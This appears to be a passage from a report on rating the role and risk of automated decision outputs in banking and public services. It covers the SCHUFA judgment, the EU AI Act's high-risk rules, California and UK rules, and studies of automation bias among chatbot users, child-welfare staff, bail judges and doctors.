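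The tiers overlap because any one listed feature is enough to place a system in a tier. For example, a tool that summarises student applications for the admissions office is read-only, which is a low-risk feature. It also informs internal decisions, which is a moderate-risk feature, and it could count as admissions screening, which is a high-risk example. Stanford does not state which tier takes priority, but the cautious choice is the highest.

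Kandikatla and Radeljić match the level of human oversight to the risk. If the risk is medium or high, a person takes part in the decisions. If it is low, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. Having a person take part in decisions instead of only monitoring them can turn a gating output into an advisory one, so an organisation should go back to step 2 after setting the checks. Kandikatla and Radeljić also acknowledge that human review can delay urgent decisions, and that the reviewer may take the blame for a failure that began in an opaque system.

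In Canada, a 2019 Treasury Board Secretariat directive requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy automated decision systems. According to Das and colleagues, the assessment evaluates possible effects on rights, fairness and administrative accountability, so it covers harms to the public that a bank's materiality rating could leave out.

Checks can also limit how an organisation uses an output. A bank may urgently need a model before it has finished validating it, that is, evaluating whether the model performs as expected. Under SR 26-2, the bank can then restrict the model's use or monitor its results more closely. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it need only identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

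The table applies the steps to the bank from the previous section, whose finance department, branches and online card service all use the same score. While listing these uses, the bank finds a fourth, in which its marketing department automatically sends card offers to everyone who scores above 700. The ratings are illustrative.

| Use of the score | Role | Harm to a customer if wrong | Would anyone notice? | Could anyone undo it? | Checks |
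|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance averages it across all customers | Informational | Low | Yes, when losses differ from the forecast | Yes | Compare with actual losses each year |
| Branch software recommends approval or refusal | Advisory | High | Sometimes, if the officer reads the file | Yes, until the officer decides | Test the influence on officers; review some refusals |
| Card service refuses everyone below 640 | Gating | Medium | Rarely, unless the applicant complains | Partly | Re-examine a random sample of refusals; allow appeals |
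| Marketing sends offers above 700 | Gating | Low | Almost never | Yes, in the next mailing | Check the cut-off and the data once a year |

The last two rows have the same role but need different checks, because a person who gets no advertisement can still apply for a card. The branch recommendation may deserve more attention than the marketing rule, even though an officer makes the final decision. An organisation that ranked its uses by role alone would rank the marketing rule higher.

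### Events that force a new rating

Stanford requires a classification before deployment and an update whenever a system's capabilities change. It also expects owners to keep reassessing their systems for changes in scope or risk. This reassessment is important because a system's role can change while its capabilities stay the same, as in the earlier example of the branch manager.

Several events should reopen a rating:

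- **A new use.** SR 26-2 recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, together with a review of the existing controls.
- **A new cut-off, default or instruction to staff.** Each of these can change what happens to a case without any change to the model.
- **The loss of a check.** The medium rating for Drug B depends on the sample test. If the manufacturer stopped testing samples, the AI system's influence would rise, and under the FDA's method so would the model risk.
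- **New data or a different population.** The FDA warns that a model's performance may change when new inputs differ from the data on which the developers trained it. Banks also have to watch for changes in their products, clients and markets.
- **A surprising result.** An owner may have assumed that staff rarely follow a recommendation, until a test shows that they nearly always do.

An organisation can build some of these triggers into its software, for example by blocking a change to the cut-off until someone has updated the rating. It also needs a date for the next review, because habits can change without any change to a setting, as when officers gradually stop reading the files behind a recommendation.

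### Owners who understate the role

The person or department that owns a use usually knows most about it and supplies much of the information for the rating. The owner also has a reason to understate the role, because a lower rating brings lighter requirements. At Stanford, a tool that counts as purely informational needs a checklist, while a high-risk tool needs a yearly review. The FDA ties the evidence it expects for a model to the risk, so a drug company that rates the model's influence as low can expect to provide less evidence.

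Das and colleagues found that a large share of the systems in Canada's register offer what they call informational support, such as searching, summarising and drafting. They argue that these systems still influence decisions indirectly, because officers who once interpreted documents now check the system's version. A summary may narrow the range of views that officers consider.

Descriptions of individual systems can also leave the role unclear. One tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Das and colleagues class it as prescriptive, meaning it recommends or directs what officers do. Under the definitions given earlier, it is informational if it only highlights text, but an officer who reads only that text may miss a fact that would have changed the outcome. Another system identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation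 would change nothing. Its output is advisory or informational if staff still look at each case, but it is gating if the cases are removed from the queue, and every mistake could then leave someone with the wrong payment.

None of this proves that owners understate roles deliberately. An agency might give a vague description because nobody asked it for a clearer one. Das and colleagues studied what agencies wrote in the register, not how officers work. Their categories also depend on interpretation, and they did not calculate how often different coders agreed.

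An organisation can correct a rating that is too low, whatever the owner's motive, by measuring how much the score influences decisions. Checking for a gating role is easy, because a tester only has to submit a case and see whether it is decided without anyone acting on it. To measure the influence of an "informational" score, the organisation can repeat the earlier comparison, showing high scores to one group of staff and low scores to another. If the groups' decisions differ widely, the score needs stricter checks, even if it still counts as informational.

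However, a small test can wrongly reassure the organisation. If officers approve 60% of cases with a high score and 50% of cases with a low one, and each group has 100 decisions, the difference is 10 percentage points. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the result is consistent with the score having no influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the organisation needs nearly 400 decisions in each group. An owner who wants a low rating could run a small test and report that it found no significant effect. The organisation can prevent this by basing the rating on the largest influence within the margin of error, which here is 24 points.

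Who runs the test also matters. SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing in the bank to bring about changes. Such a reviewer could choose the test cases and keep the owner from coaching the staff. Officers may still read more carefully when they know someone is testing them, so a low result is weaker evidence than a high one.

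Measuring an output's influence works best when decisions are frequent and similar. A committee that decides 30 unusual cases a year would need about 25 years to produce enough real decisions for the test above, and invented cases may not capture what makes the real ones difficult. For such uses, it is safer to assume that the output has a strong influence and base the checks on how serious the consequences are.

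## Where the law draws the line between support and decision

A court or regulator can treat a score as a decision even if an organisation describes it as informational. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that software makes by itself. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many that only help a person decide. Neither law uses the categories informational, advisory and gating, and they draw the line between support and decision in different places.

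### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The card service described earlier, which refuses everyone below 640 without review, is a clear case. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

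It was less clear who makes the decision when one company computes the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies businesses with information about consumers' creditworthiness, including scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained broadly how it calculates scores, but would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights because it considered them trade secrets.

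According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), OQ's score was 85.96%. If this was her probability of repaying, her default risk was about 14%. By the formula given earlier, a lender should refuse her if a default costs more than about six times as much as a lost good customer, and accept her if it costs less. OQ could not learn from the number alone why the lender had refused her, or whether a mistake in the data had caused the refusal.

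SCHUFA also argued that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In December 2023 the Court answered yes. It worked through three conditions:

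1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person.
3. **The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

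The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but SCHUFA would not have to provide it, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22.

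As a result, Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring, even if nobody objects, unless one of the three exceptions applies. German law has a rule on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates only how companies use a score, not how they calculate it.

The argument about a gap is weaker when a bank computes its own scores, because the bank knows which factors it used and can explain them to the applicant. The main question is therefore whether the bank's refusal is solely automated.

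### A status that depends on the buyer

Verfassungsblog welcomes the judgment but points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone, and not when another treats it as one factor among several. Credit agencies have to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, so an agency would need to know in advance how each buyer will use a score. Employers and insurers also buy these scores, which makes their use even harder to predict.

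One reply, found in the Court's reasoning, is that the alternative would leave people like OQ with nobody who could explain their score. An agency could also require its customers to report how they use its scores. But those customers would have a reason to understate their reliance on the scores, just as a system's owners have a reason to understate its role.

Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. It cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, regardless of how others use the score. A rule like this would have given OQ much of what she asked for. But Article 22 is also a prohibition, so if every score were a decision, an agency would need one of the three exceptions even for a score that a lender barely looked at. A duty to disclose every score, without the prohibition,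 would give consumers the missing information with less disruption, although legislators would probably have to create it.

The Court also did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse applicants with low scores. But a bank might have refused many of those applicants anyway, so a high refusal rate, like the agreement rates discussed earlier, does not establish how much the score influenced the decisions. To show that it does not rely strongly on a score, a bank needs better evidence, such as a comparison of decisions made with and without it.

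The Court's test depends more on how much a score influences the decision than on the score's role. Suppose a bank employee signs every refusal, but almost always refuses applicants with low scores. The score is informational or advisory under the definitions used here, because no application is decided until the employee acts. Under the SCHUFA judgment, calculating the score could still count as an automated decision.

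### Credit scores under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. One entry covers AI systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements meant to make them accurate and limit the risks to people's health, safety and rights.

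The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission reads these rules. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In the draft, a system is high-risk if it expresses a person's creditworthiness as a number to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. This includes systems that credit agencies use to score people for other companies' decisions. The AI Act therefore avoids the difficulty that Verfassungsblog found in the SCHUFA judgment. The provider has to determine the risk class before the system goes on the market, and the class does not depend on how strongly each bank relies on the score.

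The entry does not cover systems that assess only companies, or systems intended solely for credit that the Commission considers non-essential, such as travel loans and premium credit cards. It also excludes systems that only set prices, even if they use data from a credit assessment.

Another exception covers systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if a bank later uses their output to assess creditworthiness. A fraud flag that automatically stops a loan application can therefore fall outside the high-risk class, while a credit score that an officer only reads falls inside it, even though both can lead to a refusal.

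The Act also applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. A handwritten rule that refuses everyone who scores below 640 is probably not an AI system by itself. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to it, because that article covers any automated processing of personal data.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III if its task fits at least one of four descriptions. The examples come from the European Commission's draft.

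| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
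| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the specific case |

The provider assesses its own system. If it claims an exemption, it has to document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can re-examine the classification and impose fines if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

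A provider whose system meets one of the four conditions does not have to show separately that the system poses no significant risk. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. It also reads them in light of a general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act's explanatory text describes such a system as one that has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision made by a person or a machine.

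Material influence resembles influence as defined earlier, but a provider judges it in advance from the system's intended tasks and does not have to measure how people respond to the output. The judgment can therefore be wrong. For example, the Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the tool only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports. If officials read only the summaries in practice, the second reason would no longer hold, and a diagnosis missing from a summary could change the outcome.

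The Commission is stricter when an output addresses the case itself. Under paragraph 108 of the draft, a preparatory system may give an official general input, such as the relevant law or internal guidelines. A system intended to produce "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" is not preparatory, because the Commission considers its role decisive, and nobody has to show that officials follow the recommendation.

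This distinction is close to the one between informational and advisory outputs, but not identical to it. A bare statement that an applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting is informational, but it also evaluates the applicant's case, so it goes beyond what the Commission means by preparation.

A system that only identifies which office or official should assess a benefit application falls outside Annex III, because it does not evaluate whether the applicant is eligible. But a system that assesses a healthcare application to determine whether an outside body should examine it in depth is high-risk, even if an official decides whether to forward the application.

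### Why profiling rules out an exemption

A system that falls under Annex III and profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task fits one of the four exemptions. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgment about them. Estimating whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, as everyone in the SCHUFA case accepted. A bank therefore cannot exempt a personal credit score by describing it as preparation for an officer's decision.

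Profiling can also rule out an exemption when the people profiled are the decision-makers. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses a system to look for departures from its earlier hiring decisions. That use could fit the third exemption, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the system remains high-risk.

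### Adding a human reviewer

Under paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft rules, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by requiring an employee to approve every result, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. For example, a system that evaluates creditworthiness still does so when a loan officer has to approve the outcome.

Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If adding it removed a system from the high-risk class, a provider could avoid the other requirements by meeting this one.

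Under paragraph 71, human involvement plays a limited part in classifying a system. How people work with the system can help show that its task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves work someone has already completed. For example, a tool that checks an official's decision letter for contradictions may qualify for an exemption because the official reached a conclusion before using it. Adding an approval button to software that recommends refusals does not show that the software meets any of these conditions.

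An approval step can still be worthwhile because it may turn a gating output into an advisory one and give the employee a chance to stop a mistake. The bank can record the output's new role in its inventory, but the system remains high-risk.

### Linked systems

A provider might also try to split a high-risk system into smaller parts. Suppose one AI module extracts an applicant's income and debts from bank statements, a second estimates how stable the income is, and a third uses both results to recommend a decision. The first module looks like a narrow procedural tool on its own.

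Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission treats linked AI systems as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Paragraph 90 adds that a part of such a system cannot use an exemption, even if it would qualify on its own. All three modules in the example would belong to one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that carry out a high-risk purpose through a series of linked actions.

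The Commission's stated reason for assessing the parts together is to prevent providers from avoiding the rules through system design. Another reason is that an error in one part can lead to a wrong result in a later one. If the first module reads a monthly income of $4,000 as $400, an applicant who pays $800 a month towards debts appears to spend twice their income on them. The third module may then recommend a refusal even though it works as intended, and a test of that module alone would not reveal the problem.

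A procedural or preparatory part can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence individual cases. But the line between separate and combined systems is not always clear. The Commission excludes a pricing system that uses data from a credit assessment, but includes a system that combines assessment and pricing in one process. A bank that runs two programs that exchange data every night may be able to argue for either classification.

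### One score in the inventory and in law

A bank may list a score as informational because loan officers see it beside the rest of the file, without a recommendation. Even if that entry is correct, the scoring system can still be high-risk because its purpose is to evaluate people's creditworthiness. The table shows how the draft guidelines would probably apply if the bank from the earlier examples operated in the EU and used AI for each task.

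| Use | Role in the bank's inventory | Likely class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A loan officer reads the score beside the file | Informational | High-risk |
| Branch software recommends approval or refusal | Advisory | High-risk |
| The online card service refuses everyone below 640 | Gating | High-risk, unless intended solely for premium cards |
| A separate system monitors loans already granted | Informational | Not high-risk |
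| A separate system selects customers for advertising | Gating | Not high-risk if it plays no part in assessing creditworthiness |

The word "separate" matters in the last two rows. A system that both scores loan applicants and monitors existing loans is high-risk, although the requirements apply only to its high-risk purpose. A bank therefore needs to record both the legal class of each system and the role of each output, because it cannot work out one from the other.

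If the bank buys a system for monitoring existing loans and starts using it to decide on new applications, it may take on the legal obligations of a provider, as the European Commission notes. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by excluding credit decisions in its terms of service. If its sales materials and examples promote that use, the Commission considers it part of the system's intended purpose.

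### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. The Commission had not adopted the final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the examples and the wording of paragraph 108 could still change. The exclusion of profiling is less likely to change soon because it is in the Act itself.

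According to Legal 500, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to a system already on the market or in use before the application date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an older scoring system beyond December 2027 without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The GDPR already applies to such a system, but it may change too. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, EU member states have agreed a negotiating position on amendments, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

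### Human involvement in California and the UK

In California and the UK, more depends on what the human reviewer does. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which became final in 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer's involvement to count, the reviewer must:

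- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants. A recruiter who does not understand the scores fails the first condition, one who looks at nothing else probably fails the second, and one who cannot depart from the score fails the third. If the recruiter meets all three, the technology falls outside the definition, even if she gives the score much weight. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have been closer to the SCHUFA test, but the agency dropped that part.

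Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations count lending as a significant decision, but California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover, so many ordinary loan decisions fall outside the regulations.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new text, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, but it requires safeguards, such as a right to human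 intervention, and keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

The tests can give different answers about the same reviewer. Suppose a trained loan officer reads every file and has the authority to approve anyone, but refuses 97 of 100 applicants who have low scores from a credit agency. In the EU, the agency's calculation of the score could be an automated decision, because the lender seems to draw strongly on it. Under California's three conditions, the officer's involvement would count, so the software would fall outside the definition even if no exemption applied to the data. The answer is less certain in the UK. The officer's authority and reading of the file suggest meaningful involvement, but the weight given to the score suggests otherwise. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them because the Court of Justice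 delivered it after the UK left the EU.

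## When advice works as a gate

A person decides whether to act on an advisory output, and many organisations treat that person as the safeguard against its errors. The safeguard is weak if the person approves almost everything the software recommends. In the earlier lending example, an automatic rule refused 95 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants. If the software only recommended those refusals, and loan officers followed four out of five of the recommendations, 76 good borrowers would still be refused loans.

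The argument that an advisory label gives little protection has three premises: reviewers usually follow the output, they follow it even when it is wrong, and the organisation still counts their review as a safeguard. Researchers call the reviewers' behaviour automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

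### Following wrong advice

Recent experiments with chatbots support the premise that people follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. Their participants solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). They could consult a chatbot, which answered some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

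Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment with 359 people in which those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. With wrong advice, their accuracy fell to about 31%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People who enjoy hard thinking resisted wrong advice more often, while people with high trust in the technology resisted it less. Across all the experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people accepted wrong answers 73.2% of the time, according to Ars Technica figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

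These rates probably overstate how often a professional would follow a wrong recommendation. The participants chose to ask the chatbot, so many may already have been unsure of the answer, and little depended on the result. Shaw and Nave also note that relying on AI is not inherently irrational (*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs*, 2026). Their chatbot was wrong half the time, but following a much more accurate system could make sense.

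Other research suggests that effort and motivation matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when doing so took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. All four studies without automation bias used experts, on tasks that fitted their own work. The premise is therefore well supported for people who have little reason to check, and less so for experts.

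### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how experts respond to wrong scores on the job. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

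The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, often by reading them as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Their analysis covers 11,802 reports and leaves out those that the law required staff to investigate.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, hotline staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if staff had relied only on the displayed score. The social workers who then visited the families accepted for services more than half of the cases whose score was too low, but only 15% of the others. The hotline staff had apparently noticed signs of risk that the score did not reflect.

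Staff were less successful when the score was too high. Except in the highest band, they investigated overscored reports at about the same rate as correctly scored ones. When the software wrongly labelled a report as mandatory, staff investigated it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that label. Staff investigated about 45% of all reports, so some of those families might have been investigated anyway because of what the caller said.

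The score influenced the staff. For reports whose correctly calculated score met the mandatory threshold, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards. But the staff also used other information and departed from the score in many cases. The study is limited because most of the errors were small and a "correct" score was only what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Still, it shows that experts can catch some of a system's errors without knowing that anything is wrong with it.

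### Judges who override

Bail judges often override algorithmic advice, but frequent overrides do not necessarily mean that their review works. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

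To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with what the algorithm's would have been if it had released the same share of defendants. The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again. Holding the release rate constant matters because a lenient judge would otherwise look worse than a strict one just for releasing more people.

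A detained defendant cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers therefore used the court's nearly random assignment of judges. Where a judge released almost everyone below a certain risk score, they could see how that group behaved, including defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. They then extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone in the group.

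By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and seem to have made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

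The comparison uses misconduct as its only measure. That is reasonable here because the law required these judges to consider nothing else, but it would not be for a decision with several legitimate goals. The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and new violent offences.

The premise that reviewers usually follow the output therefore holds less well for these judges than for the chatbot users. Human review still gave little protection on average, because most judges disagreed with the algorithm in the wrong cases. A court administrator who saw only the 18% override rate might have concluded that the judges were checking the algorithm effectively.

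### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test whether adding a person to an AI system improves its decisions. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

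The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One of the experiments shows both patterns with an AI system that was 73% accurate on each task:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
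| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best where staff could do the job well without the model. But organisations often buy a model because it predicts better than their staff do, and in those cases a reviewer is more likely to lower the model's accuracy.

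Newer research on generative AI shows the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so these estimates may contain errors that a manual review would have caught.

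Showing people an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, however, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, although this does not prove that the explanations caused the improvements.

Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

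Average performance is not enough to judge whether a reviewer is worth having. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy might still catch the few errors that would kill a patient. That benefit would not be visible in these averages, so an organisation worried about rare but serious errors has to test for them directly.

### How accurate advice can worsen decisions

Advice can lead to worse decisions even if it is correct and people respond to it rationally. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The person weighs the time and effort of gathering information against the benefit of a better decision, while the paper evaluates only the quality of the final decision.

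In one example, a doctor must decide whom to treat. Treatment is worth 3 points for a severely ill patient, 1 point for a low-risk patient, and −3 points for a patient whom it would harm. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor can order tests, whose cost depends on how much they reduce her uncertainty. Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy, the sum of −p × log p over the possible patient types, where p is the probability of each type.

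An AI system then identifies, without error, which patients are severely ill and shows the doctor. The table gives rounded results per 1,000 patients, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Patients | Number | Points per treatment | Treated without AI advice | Treated with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
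| **Total points** | | | **364** | **300** |

The advice helps the doctor treat every severely ill patient and avoid every harmful treatment, but the total benefit falls by 17.6%. Without the advice, the chance of finding a severely ill patient makes testing worthwhile, and the tests also identify many low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. Once the AI has found all the severely ill patients, further tests can gain at most 1 point per patient. That isn't enough to justify testing, so the doctor stops, and 133 low-risk patients go untreated.

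The doctor is better off, because the effort of testing was equivalent to losing 244 points. After subtracting that effort, her result rises from 120 to 300. If the hospital only wanted to save effort, it would welcome the change. If it wants the best treatment for patients, it should make the tests easier for the doctor or require them in some cases.

Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states, for example when a loan officer needs to know only whether an applicant will repay. With three states, such as "will repay", "will default" and "would repay a smaller loan", it can happen but does not have to. The proof also assumes that people know how reliable the advice is. An officer who trusts a faulty score too much can make worse decisions even when there are only two states.

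Advice can also draw attention to the wrong distinction. In another example, a reviewer sorts cases into three urgent categories, each worth 30 points if correct, and one routine category worth 5. The AI's advice often makes the routine category seem more likely, so the reviewer gives it more attention and makes more mistakes among the urgent ones. The quality of the decisions falls by about 0.6%, even though the advice is informative.

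More informative advice can at first make decisions worse, because people stop checking. Decisions improve only once the advice is good enough to replace the checks. These are mathematical results that Chen and colleagues did not test on real staff. They recommend that organisations record follow-up tests, searches and record reviews as well as final decisions.

### Working conditions that turn advice into a gate

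Whether a reviewer catches errors depends partly on the job her organisation gives her. Suppose a loan officer must decide 60 applications in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her seven and a half minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can read at most 22, and her other 38 decisions must rest on something quicker, most likely the AI's recommendation.

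The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Some studies found that it increases automation bias, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that other research disagrees and that the effect may depend on the task. The bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges usually made their decisions beforehand from a written report. They still overrode the algorithm often, so a lack of time does not always produce agreement and may instead lead to hasty disagreement.

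Access to other evidence probably matters more. The staff in Allegheny County heard or read what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records. When the software wrongly read a record as zero, the correct information was still in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason the staff caught errors. An officer who sees only the score and a summary generated from the same faulty data has no independent evidence to check the score against.

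The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. Staff hired afterwards may never learn to read the records without the score. A review that works in the first year could therefore weaken as experienced staff leave, even if the software and procedures stay the same.

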